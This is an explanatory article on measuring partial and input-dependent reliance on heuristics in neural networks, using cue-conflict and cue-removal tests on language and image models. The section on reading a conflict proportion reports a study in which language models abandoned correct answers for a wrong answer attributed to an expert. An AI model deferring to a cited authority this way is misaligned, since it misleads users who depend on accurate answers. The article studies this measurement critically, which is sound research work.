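# Partial and Input-Dependent Reliance on Heuristics in AI Models: How to Measure It and State It Testably

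## What it means to rely on a heuristic partly or only on some inputs

A heuristic, or shortcut, is a simple decision rule that gives the right answer on many inputs but fails on identifiable others. Neural networks often learn such rules from their training examples, but many rely on a heuristic only partly. A model may use the heuristic on some inputs and a procedure that works across the whole task on others, or both may influence every answer. Researchers have developed tests that detect partial reliance from a model's answers and methods that trace it to the model's internal computation.

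### One task and two ways of doing it

In English, a verb agrees in number with its subject, so "the key to the cabinets" takes "is", although a plural noun stands right before the verb. One heuristic is to match the verb to the nearest noun. This works for "the black cat sneezes" but wrongly gives "are" for "the key to the cabinets". A general mechanism is a procedure that gives the right answer across the whole task, including where the heuristic fails. Here, it is to find the subject and match the verb to it. The heuristic and the general mechanism are both decision procedures, or ways of getting from an input to an answer. Each needs a cue, which is a property of the input that a decision procedure can use. The cue is the number of the nearest noun for the heuristic and the number of the subject for the general mechanism.

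People sometimes follow the wrong cue too. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) describes experiments in which speakers heard or read an opening like the one about the key and continued it with "are". Linguists call this effect agreement attraction and call the misleading noun an attractor.

The heuristic does very well on ordinary text. According to *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018), 95% of the subject–verb pairs in a corpus of English Wikipedia had no attractor between subject and verb, and only 0.25% had three or more. The two procedures choose the same verb for that 95%. A language model, a network that learns to predict the next word of a text, could therefore get about 95% of Wikipedia's verbs right without identifying a subject. People ask whether a model "really" solves a task because a high score on ordinary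 inputs is consistent with either answer.

Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, found small language models using heuristics of this kind. They tested models with between 14 million and 410 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) at many points in training. Early on, the models preferred "is", the more frequent word, to "are" almost regardless of the subject. Then the word before the verb began to affect their choice. When that word was a plural noun, accuracy rose for plural subjects and fell for singular ones. Later still, accuracy rose for every kind of sentence. The average over all sentences showed little of this. On a test set with equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, a model that always answers "is" scores one half, the same as a model that guesses.

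### Shortcuts as decision rules

This worry predates today's language models. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave one explanation for a variety of failures. They noted that any network implements a decision rule that relates inputs to outputs, and that these rules can be sorted by the tests they pass. Some rules fail even on the training examples. Others fit the training examples but fail on new examples from the same source. Shortcuts pass both tests but fail when the data change systematically, while the intended solution still works.

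Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network to classify pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could separate the categories: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network easily classified new pictures arranged the same way, but its performance fell to random guessing when location no longer matched category, so it had learned location. The same thing happens in practice. Networks that recognised cows on grass failed on cows at the beach, and one that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan.

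Geirhos and colleagues attributed the surprise at such cases to a tacit assumption that human-like performance implies a human-like strategy. They recommended not crediting a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains the result. This is a sound rule about the burden of proof, but it gives little help when the evidence points to both a shortcut and an ability. The sorting of rules has the same limit, because it classifies a network's decision rule as a whole. A network that used shape for large stars and location for small ones would fail part of the changed test, and "shortcut" would be a true but poor description of its rule. Geirhos and colleagues noted that a decision can combine several features of an input, which cognitive scientists call cue combination, but they did not say how to measure each feature's share.

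### What "70% of the time" leaves open

Suppose a tester writes 1,000 sentences like the one about the key, all with a subject and nearest noun that differ in number. These are cue-conflict inputs, because the two cues point to different answers. The model picks the verb form that agrees with the nearest noun in 700 of them, and the tester reports that "the model relies on the heuristic 70% of the time".

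The 70% figure is a share of the conflict sentences, not of all sentences. If conflicts make up 5% of ordinary text, the model gets 3.5% of ordinary verbs wrong through the heuristic. On the other 95%, its answers don't show which procedure produced them. Even when the figure is stated this way, at least three different states of the model would yield the same 700 answers.

One is switching, in which the model uses one mechanism on some inputs and another on others. For example, the heuristic might determine the answer whenever four or more words separate the subject from the verb, as they do in 700 of the tester's sentences. Anyone could then predict the model's answer to a new conflict sentence almost certainly by counting those words. In this state, the 70% reflects the tester's choice of sentences as much as the model. It would have been 0% if none of the sentences had that much separation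 and 100% if all of them did.

In blending, two or more mechanisms contribute to the same prediction. For example, a model might choose a verb using a score that favours the subject's verb when it is positive and the nearest noun's verb when it is negative. The general mechanism adds 2 points on every sentence, and the heuristic subtracts between 1 and 4, depending on the noun. In 700 sentences the heuristic subtracts more than 2, so the model chooses the nearest noun's verb. The heuristic also lowers the score in the 300 sentences the model gets right. Some of those scores are barely positive, and a second plural noun might have made them negative. Predicting a new answer requires estimating both contributions, and when they nearly cancel, a small change of wording can reverse the choice of verb.

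The third state is chance, in which each conflict sentence gets the heuristic's answer with probability 0.7, whatever its other properties. This can happen because language models often choose each word at random, using the probabilities they have computed. If a model gives the wrong verb a probability of 0.7 in every conflict sentence, it will print that verb in about 700 sentences of 1,000. The best forecast for a new sentence is a 0.7 chance of the wrong verb, and a second run of the same sentence may give the other verb. If the same model were set to always print its most probable word, it would be wrong on all 1,000.

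These states can overlap. A probability of 0.7 may be the sum of two blended contributions, and a model that switches may still blend near the boundary between its two groups of inputs. Anyone making a claim about reliance has to specify which of these states they mean.

The difference matters to, say, a publisher who wants to use the model for proofreading. If the model switches at four words, the publisher can send the long sentences to a human editor and leave the short ones to the model. If the model follows the heuristic by chance, such sorting doesn't help. Running each sentence five times and taking the majority answer would then raise the share of conflict sentences with the wrong verb from 70% to about 84%, whereas repetition changes nothing if the model switches. If the model blends, the publisher could flag sentences with scores close to zero, but this would miss errors where the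 heuristic pushed the score far from zero.

A recent case comes close to pure blending. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses short passages that introduce a technician as "they", mention a customer as "she", and then leave a blank for the technician's pronoun. The general mechanism links "technician" to "they". One heuristic repeats the latest pronoun, "she", and another follows the occupation's stereotype, "he". For ten language models, Trinley and colleagues fitted a formula that adds contributions from all three into a single score. The formula's pronoun probabilities were close to the models' own, with similarity scores of 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 means identical. The researchers conclude that all three mechanisms are active at once and compete.

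The fit alone does not prove that much. For several of the models, the formula fit as well or slightly better without the general mechanism, so the evidence that models blend the two heuristics is stronger than the evidence that they blend all three mechanisms. Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that some other single mechanism might explain the answers equally well. Their test sentences were also English templates with only three pronouns.

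### Claims about behaviour and claims about mechanism

"The model chose the verb form that agrees with the nearest noun in 700 of 1,000 conflict sentences" is a claim about behaviour, and counting the model's answers is enough to check it. "The model detects whether the nearest noun is singular or plural and uses this to choose the verb" is a claim about mechanism, the computation that produced those answers. The count supports the second claim but doesn't establish it. For example, if every test sentence had a plural subject and a singular noun before the verb, a model that simply preferred "is", like the early-stage models of Michaelov and Arnett, would seem to follow the nearest noun even though it ignored nouns altogether.

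In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute in radically different ways, one robust and the other brittle. They infer that without examining the models' internals, nobody can tell the two apart until one fails in use. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) raises the same difficulty for comparisons between models and people, and connects it to multiple realizability, the philosophical principle that different mechanisms can realise the same function.

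Behavioural tests can help detect any heuristic that someone has already thought of. If the two models disagree on some input, a well-chosen conflict sentence can reveal the difference before anyone deploys them. If they agreed on every possible input, a user would never notice the difference. The main weakness of behavioural tests is that they cover only the inputs somebody thought to try.

Evidence that a model encodes information is easy to mistake for evidence that it uses that information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three levels. The behavioural level concerns what the model does, the representational level concerns what information its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) encode, and the mechanistic level concerns whether it causally uses that information. For example, a model's activations may encode whether a sentence's subject is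 singular or plural, while its choice of verb form depends on something else. In the book's review of claims about machine cognition, behavioural evidence dominates throughout and mechanistic evidence is scarce.

### Swapping part of a model's internal state

An interchange intervention provides mechanistic evidence. To see what part of a model's internal state controls, the experimenter replaces that part's state on one input with its state on another. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers. They hypothesize that the network adds the first two numbers, stores their sum at some location, and then adds the third.

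To test this, the experimenter runs the network on 4, 5 and 6 and records the state of that location. The experimenter then runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, which normally gives 6, but partway through overwrites the location with the recorded state. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would mean that the swap made no difference, and 15 would mean that the location carries the whole answer from the first run. An output of 12 would show that the location controls what the first two numbers contribute to the answer, but not whether it holds them already added or separately.

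The same operation can test how the model chooses verbs. The experimenter runs the model on "the key to the cabinet", for which it answers "is", but replaces the internal state at a suspected location with the state from "the key to the cabinets". The subject is "key" in both phrases. If the answer changes to "are", that location carries information about the nearest noun and the choice of verb depends on that information, which counting the model's answers could not establish.

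One successful swap is weak evidence, so researchers run many and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps whose results match the hypothesised algorithm's predictions. The 70% problem recurs with this internal measure. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. In the network's middle layers, every informative hypothesis about what the model had added so far held for some swaps and failed for others. They ask whether an explanation that succeeds on 70% of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. They interpret the partial success as switching, with the network in different computational states for different inputs. Blending would also produce partial success, as would swapping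 at a badly chosen location, so supporting the switching interpretation requires showing which inputs go with which state.

### The order of work

An investigation of partial reliance starts with the evidence that is easiest to gather, because the more demanding methods need a definite hypothesis to test. The investigator first builds inputs on which the cues disagree, and pairs of inputs that differ in whether one cue is present. The investigator then uses them to measure reliance on the heuristic, reporting the denominator with every percentage. Next, the investigator looks for the input property, if there is one, that governs when the model follows the heuristic. A statistical test can then distinguish switching from chance. After that, the investigator can check whether the heuristic produced individual answers. Examining the model's internals comes late, if at all, because it requires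 access to the model's activations and the means to change them, which, as Barez and colleagues note, are often unavailable for deployed models. The investigator writes the claim last and limits it to the inputs and the kind of evidence that the earlier steps covered.

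## Testing with cues that point to different answers

A heuristic and a general mechanism give the same answer on most inputs, so testing which one a model uses means finding or building inputs on which they differ. In a cue-conflict test, the tester writes down the answer each candidate procedure would produce, builds inputs on which those answers differ, adds control inputs, and counts how many of the model's answers follow each cue and how many follow neither.

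### Building the test

Writing down the answer each mechanism would give often shows that a planned test can't settle the question. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" One heuristic picks the quantity with the larger number, and another picks the quantity with the larger unit. The general mechanism converts both quantities to the same unit and compares them. The number heuristic gives 110 cm and conversion gives 1.2 m, so the question separates those two. But the unit heuristic also gives 1.2 m, so a second question is needed to distinguish it from conversion.

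| Question | Larger number | Larger unit | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 cm or 1.2 m? | 110 cm | 1.2 m | 1.2 m |
| 150 cm or 1.2 m? | 150 cm | 1.2 m | 150 cm |
| 150 cm or 110 cm? | 150 cm | no answer | 150 cm |
| 5 cm or 5 m? | no answer | 5 m | 5 m |
| 7 m or 2 cm? | 7 m | 7 m | 7 m |

The first two rows are the cue-conflict inputs. The tester needs both because each question has only two possible answers, so one row can't distinguish all three procedures. Answering 1.2 m both times is consistent with the unit heuristic, while a model that converts the units will answer 1.2 m and then 150 cm.

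The other rows are controls. In the third and fourth, only one cue distinguishes the quantities. If a model can't tell that 5 m is more than 5 cm, its failure to follow the unit in a conflict may only mean that it can't read units. In the last row the cues agree, so a wrong answer must come from something else, such as a confusing question format. Such errors will also occur on the conflict inputs, and a careful tester corrects for those that match the heuristic's answer by accident. Asking every question with the options in both orders also helps, because a model that always names the first option could otherwise seem to follow a cue.

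Suppose that on 1,000 conflict questions a model follows the number 560 times and the unit 240 times, and the other 200 times it answers that the quantities are equal or gives an unusable reply. The model follows the number in 56% of all answers and in 70% of the answers that follow either cue. Both figures are conflict proportions, and a reader can't tell which one a tester has reported unless the tester states the denominator.

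### Word overlap between sentences

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reported an early test of this kind for language. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models answered "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. This heuristic gives the right answer when the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer when the first is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

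They suspected this because 2,158 examples in MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs usually used to train such models, supported the heuristic and 261 contradicted it. They also considered two narrower heuristics. Under the first, a sentence entails any unbroken string of words within it, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". Under the second, a sentence entails any complete phrase or clause within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

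Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), has five sentence templates on which each of the three heuristics is right and five on which it is wrong. Each template has 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000. McCoy and colleagues chose a vocabulary in which nearly any noun could sensibly be the subject or object of any verb, so that a model couldn't reject a sentence just because it described something odd. They also chose verbs that had appeared at least 50 times in the training data in each construction the test required. Otherwise, a model might fail because the construction was missing from its training data.

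The four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, then among the best, were almost always right when the heuristic was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases. Guessing would have given 50%, so these scores show that the models were consistently giving the heuristic's answer.

BERT's failures were uneven, though. It correctly rejected 39% of the pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but none of the pairs like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Both kinds test the same heuristic, so BERT's average depends partly on how many pairs of each kind the test contains.

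Later language models have done better on HANS when given solved examples in the prompt. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families that had been trained only to predict text. The models did poorly when they saw only the question. A single solved example improved their accuracy considerably, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples. Memorised test items probably don't explain the improvement, because Madaan and colleagues found almost no overlap between HANS and the training text of two models they trained themselves.

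But overall accuracy on HANS is a poor measure of whether a model has stopped using the heuristic. Half of the pairs are entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. The conflict half needs its own score. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) looked at that half alone and found that, after ordinary training on the task, language models often gave the correct answer a low probability. This fits the overlap heuristic, but it would also fit a general bias towards "entailment", which a control set with little word overlap could detect.

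### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) introduced the standard test for images in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They wanted to know whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the usual kind of network for recognising images, identify an object by its shape or its surface texture. Ordinary photographs can't show which, because a cat in a photograph has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur.

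Geirhos and colleagues first tested CNNs on images with one cue. The CNNs recognised patches of texture almost perfectly, but did much worse than people on black silhouettes and worse still on line drawings. This could mean that CNNs depend on texture, or that they do badly on any image that looks unlike the photographs they were trained on. Conflict images avoid part of this problem because they look more like photographs. The team made them by style transfer, in which an algorithm repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. One example has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

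The test has 1,280 such images, made from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures in 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues used only source pictures that all four of their CNNs classified correctly, so the networks could recognize both sources of every mixed image. They also tested people and told them there was no right or wrong answer. Instructing them to name the object's shape would have determined their answers.

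They reported the result as a ratio, now known as shape bias:

shape bias = correct shape answers / (correct shape answers + correct texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, had a shape bias of 22.1%, so 77.9% of its answers that matched either cue named the texture. The other three CNNs ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. Its shape bias was 81%, so the measure rose after a change in training that should raise it.

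The denominator leaves out answers that named neither the shape nor the texture. Geirhos and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and CNNs to recognise.

### What the shape-bias ratio leaves out

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, examined the test in detail because researchers were still using it widely and reaching opposite conclusions with it. Among CNNs that differed only in training, those with more texture bias were more accurate on ordinary photographs, but among different network designs with the same training, those with more shape bias were more accurate.

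One of their objections is that shape bias doesn't reflect how often a model names either the shape or the texture correctly. Suppose a model names the correct shape on 8% of the conflict images and the correct texture on 2%. Its shape bias is 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8. A model that names the correct shape on 80% and the correct texture on 20% has the same shape bias, 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8, even though it names one of the two correctly on every image and the first model does so on only 10%.

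Shape bias can also rise when a model gets no better at recognising shape. If the second model's texture accuracy fell from 20% to 5% while its shape accuracy stayed at 80%, its shape bias would rise to 0.94. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they gradually reduced the precision of the numbers stored in CNNs from 32 bits to 2. The CNNs got worse at recognising ordinary photographs, shape alone and texture alone, while their shape bias on the conflict images went up.

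They also object to the images themselves. Style transfer defines shape and texture by the internal features of a neural network, and the two can leak into each other. Some of the "textures" are many small objects side by side, such as bottles, and each bottle still has an outline. To test for leakage, Kim and colleagues checked whether the categories that networks recognised by shape in the conflict images were also recognised in silhouettes and line drawings. The match was mainly with line drawings, so the conflict images don't represent an object's overall form well. Texture recognition was also correlated with recognition of the shape drawings. This suggests leakage but doesn't prove it, since some categories may be easy to recognise by any cue.

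The method also does not ensure that the two cues are equally strong. In one image, elephant skin hides a keyboard's shape, and in another, clocks hide a bear's outline. Labeling the first image "elephant" is not evidence that a model favors texture over shape, because the image has no readable shape.

Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in conflict images. They got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42%. Agreement between raters was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. These figures also cast some doubt on the human score of 95.9%. If people can often identify the shape but usually can't identify the texture, they will answer with the shape whichever cue they prefer.

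The last objection is that the CNNs choose among 1,000 labels, but the test considers only a preselected set. If a CNN ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, and the set includes cats but not rabbits, the test credits it with answering "cat". With the restricted set, the CNNs Kim and colleagues tested named the correct shape on 20% of the images and the correct texture on 30%. With all labels included, the figures were 4% and 21%, so three quarters of the answers matched neither cue.

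Those averages imply that the restriction raises shape bias from 0.16 to 0.40, but most of the ratios that Kim and colleagues list for individual models change much less. ResNet-50's, for example, rises from 0.19 to 0.22. The restriction clearly exaggerates how much CNNs recognise in these images, but its effect on which cue they seem to prefer is less certain.

### A replacement with one cue per image

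Kim and colleagues built a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, with 20 categories and 300 source images for each. For ten categories, such as clocks and hourglasses, they made shape images by drawing white contours on black. For the other ten, such as strawberries and cheetahs, they made texture images by cutting patches from inside the object and rearranging them. People identified the shapes 99% of the time (kappa 0.98) and the textures 87% of the time (kappa 0.80). CNNs averaged 46% on shapes and 63% on textures over all labels. The comparison with the old images somewhat favors the new ones, because people had to name two things in each conflict image but only one in each new image.

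The score uses the rank of the correct label among all of a model's predictions:

sensitivity = (1/N) × (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N)

N is the number of images with that cue, and r is the correct label's rank on each. A correct label ranked first scores 1, second 1/2 and hundredth 1/100, while accuracy counts the last two as 0. If the correct label ranks first, second and fourth on three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.58. Each model gets one score for shape and one for texture. Kim and colleagues also divide the shape score by the sum of the two to calculate a preference, but the separate scores remain visible.

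On this test, ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, so it showed almost no texture bias. Kim and colleagues note that this agrees with the results of Burgert and colleagues, who suppressed one cue at a time. BagNet-9, a CNN that processes images only in small patches, scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, as expected from its design.

Kim and colleagues then compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways. Four families of training methods should have pushed the networks towards shape. The new test detected a statistically significant shift for all four, while the old test detected one for two. The two tests disagreed most about adversarial training, which makes a network resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image. With one of the strongest versions of this training, shape bias on the old conflict images rose from 0.22 to 0.74, but on the new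 images the shape score fell from 0.56 to 0.43 and the texture score also fell slightly.

Kim and colleagues treat this as evidence against the old test because they assumed adversarial training would favour neither cue. But a network could get worse at recognising line drawings and still classify images by shape more often when shape and texture disagree.

Each image in REFINED-BIAS has only one cue, so the test measures how well a model can use shape or texture alone. ResNet-50 could use both cues about equally well and still follow texture in most conflicts, in which case both tests' results would be correct. Of the four steps, Kim and colleagues have greatly improved the single-cue controls, but a tester who wants to know which cue a model follows when they disagree still needs conflict inputs.

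Kim and colleagues' choice of categories may also introduce a bias. They measure shape on clocks and hourglasses and texture on strawberries and cheetahs, with no category in both groups. A model that was simply better at recognising clocks than strawberries would appear to rely more on shape. The categories also make clear results more likely, because they were picked for being easy for people to recognise by one cue. When Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with less distinctive categories, none of the four shape-promoting families showed a significant shift, but adversarial training did. They conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive categories. Their findings may therefore not apply to boats, cars and other things with no distinctive texture.

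### Conflict tests on language models

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, turned this into a series of cue-conflict tests. The heuristic is to walk when the destination is close. The general mechanism takes account of an unstated constraint, in this case that the car must be at the car wash.

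The first test used the car-wash question and two similar ones on seven models whose probabilities could be read directly. Six of the seven preferred walking to the car wash, 100 metres away, in all six phrasings of the question. Across all three questions, these six models got 9 of 108 prompts right.

Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control they used trips to a coffee shop, where no constraint applies and walking is sensible if the shop is near. The models' preference for walking declined with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the constraint lowered it by a roughly constant amount. The six models switched to driving to the car wash only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. If the constraint had determined the answer, they would have preferred driving there at every distance.

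This looks like blending in the models' behaviour, though Li and colleagues make no claim about the internal computation. It also means that no single conflict proportion describes these models, because a tester would find that they nearly always follow the distance cue when the car wash is 100 metres away and never follow the wrong cue when it is 10 kilometres away.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered "drive" in all six phrasings. Its preference still changed with distance, but it only weakly favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so the constraint was enough to make it choose driving. On the conflict questions alone, it would have seemed the only model that understood the problem.

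Because of that ambiguity, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios that each have one version where the constraint applies and another where a small edit removes it. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for example, makes the object light enough for a person to carry. Each edit had to change which action human raters preferred. Ten models each chose between two labelled actions, seven times per version. Li and colleagues recorded how often each model chose the action that the constraint would require, such as driving. They used the difference between the two versions to measure whether the model's answer depended on the constraint.

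| | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

On its own, the conflict result in the first column suggests that the heuristic has little influence, since the ten models followed the misleading cue in only 0% to 20% of the trials. The second column shows that Claude Opus 4.6, which never missed a constraint that applied, behaved as if there were one in 18% of the trials without one. A model that always chose the cautious action would score 100% in the first column and 0 in the third. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of the ten by the first column and fourth by the difference in the third. The human figures are somewhat optimistic because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to decide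 which scenarios to keep.

The averages also obscure weaker results on the type of constraint that prompted this research, in which an object must be present at the destination. Models chose correctly in 73% of these trials, compared with at least 92% for every other type. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

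Li and colleagues also found a problem with scoring. Many testers use a language model to grade answers and include in its prompt what each item is meant to test. When the prompt mentioned the constraint, the grading model marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the constraint-free versions as wrong. This problem did not occur when the prompt contained only the question, the correct answer and the reply.

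The unit comparisons at the start of this section show why it is useful to vary both cues at once. Sasaki and colleagues tested seven language models on comparisons in which the gap between the numbers and the gap between the units each ranged from strongly favouring one side to strongly favouring the other. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the model they present in most detail, errors clustered where the two gaps nearly cancelled out, as in 110 cm and 1.2 m.

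Clustering alone doesn't establish that the model uses heuristics, since any imprecise method of conversion would also struggle with near-ties. Sasaki and colleagues therefore asked what predicted the model's preference on near-ties in metric lengths. The true difference in length accounted for about 2% of the variation. Two cues alone, which side had the larger number and which had the larger unit, accounted for about 76%, a pattern that imprecise conversion would not produce.

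### Reading a conflict proportion

In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), language models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint attributing a wrong answer to some source. When the source was an expert, a Gemma model followed the hint 66.0% of the time, and Claude and Qwen models did so 37.0% of the time. A reader should check four things before relying on figures like these.

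1. The denominator. The 66.0% is a share of the trials in which Gemma gave a valid answer and had got the question right without the hint. It leaves out the questions Gemma would have missed anyway, so it isn't the share of all questions on which the hint decided the answer.

2. The "neither" answers. The remaining 34.0% can include both correct answers and switches to some third option, which need separate counts. The reader should also ask how often answers move to the hinted option without a hint. The study ran a control with filler text in place of the hint, but didn't report this rate. A figure as low as the 1.3% for Claude when the hint came from an AI could therefore be noise.

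3. The strength of the cues. The same wrong option moved Claude in 37.0% of trials when an expert endorsed it and in 1.3% when an AI did. The wording of the hints differed in other ways too, so the gap can't be put down to the source alone. Either figure describes one wording of one cue.

4. The population of inputs. Every hinted question in these trials had a wrong hint, because the researchers put it there. To estimate how many errors such hints cause in ordinary use, one would also have to know how often people's questions contain a wrong hint, and how often those hints cite an expert.

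## Testing by removing or adding one cue

A model's preference in a conflict test may not show how much it depends on a cue in everyday use, where cues seldom disagree. A network that answers "elephant" for the cat with elephant skin prefers texture. But if it still recognises ordinary cats with their fur smoothed away, it doesn't need texture, because the outline is enough. Another network could choose the outline in every conflict and still fail to recognise the smoothed cats.

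To measure dependence, a tester removes one cue from ordinary inputs, leaves the rest as intact as possible, and calculates the retained accuracy:

retained accuracy = accuracy with the cue removed / accuracy on intact inputs

If a model correctly classifies 95% of intact photographs and 76% of the same photographs with texture removed, its retained accuracy is 76/95, or 0.80. A high value doesn't prove that the model ignores the cue in intact inputs, because another cue may be enough when the first is removed.

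### Removing shape, texture or colour

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) used this measure to re-examine the claim by Geirhos and colleagues that CNNs rely on texture. They removed shape by cutting each image into a grid of tiles and shuffling them. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the object's overall outline, or global shape, but leaves many of its parts whole. A 6-by-6 grid also breaks up the parts, or local shape. They removed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths out fine detail but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale.

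They checked these operations on 800 photographs by measuring how much texture and shape remained, on scales where an intact image scores 1. The texture score reflects local contrast and fine detail, and the shape score compares the edges before and after. Filtered images scored 0.52 for texture and 0.80 for shape. Images shuffled on the 6-by-6 grid scored 1.00 for texture and 0.18 for shape. Each operation mainly affected its target, but the filter removed a smaller share of the measured texture than the shuffle did of the measured shape.

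The main test used 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories, such as dogs and airplanes. Twenty people also took part. Each person saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds, then picked a name from an alphabetical list or clicked "not clear". Geirhos and colleagues had used buttons with silhouettes, which may have steered people towards shape.

| Retained accuracy | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
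|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. People also did worst without local shape, but they lost far less accuracy than a ResNet-50 with basic training. ResNet-50 retained 28% of its accuracy with basic training and 62% with more elaborate modern training, so the network design alone doesn't explain the weakness. Modern training doesn't always remove it, though, since EfficientNet retained only 24%. CLIP, a network trained on pictures with their captions, came closest to people.

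The ranking of the cues changed with the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five datasets each of ordinary photographs, medical images, and aerial or satellite images. These datasets have different numbers of categories, so the researchers corrected for guessing:

corrected retained accuracy = (accuracy with the cue removed − chance) / (accuracy on intact inputs − chance)

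With two categories, for example, guessing gives 50% accuracy. A network that falls from 95% to 50% does no better than guessing. Dividing 50 by 95 gives a retained accuracy of 0.53, but correcting for chance gives 0.

On ordinary photographs, shuffling did the most damage, and the filter and the loss of colour did little. On most of the medical datasets, which include skin lesions and blood cells, the loss of colour caused a large drop. On aerial and satellite images, the filter caused a large drop on every dataset, perhaps because fields and residential areas differ more in pattern than in outline. Training may explain part of this contrast, because most of the photograph networks in the main comparison had first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while the medical and aerial networks had trained only on their own datasets. When the aerial networks also trained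 on ImageNet first, removing texture or colour did up to 20% less damage, but the overall pattern remained.

### How far the conclusion holds

A ResNet-50 had classified most of the 800 test photographs with high confidence. Such photographs probably show typical objects with every cue clearly visible, so losing one cue may matter less than it would in a harder photograph. Results for all 1,000 ImageNet categories fit this suspicion, with average retained accuracy of 62% without texture and 24% without local shape. The harder task may also contribute to these losses, since telling apart many breeds of dog probably takes more surface detail than telling dogs from airplanes. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the categories, so the choice of photographs doesn't explain the ranking, but a network that loses more than a third of its accuracy without texture does rely on texture.

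The scoring rule made the networks look somewhat more fragile than they were. An answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5, and altered images tend to lower a network's confidence. When Burgert and colleagues counted the most probable category instead, the basic ResNet-50's figure without local shape rose from 28% to 36%.

Altered images are also unfamiliar, and a network may fail on them for that reason alone. Shuffling, for example, creates sharp lines where the tiles meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied the tile borders from a shuffled image onto the intact one. With an 8-by-8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with the borders alone and 0.07 with the full shuffle. Adding the borders therefore caused about half of the loss seen with the full shuffle, though some of that half may reflect lost shape, because the borders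 interrupt contours. Familiarity may also explain part of the advantage of modern training, which often blanks out patches of an image or pastes in patches from another. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such training resembles their shuffle.

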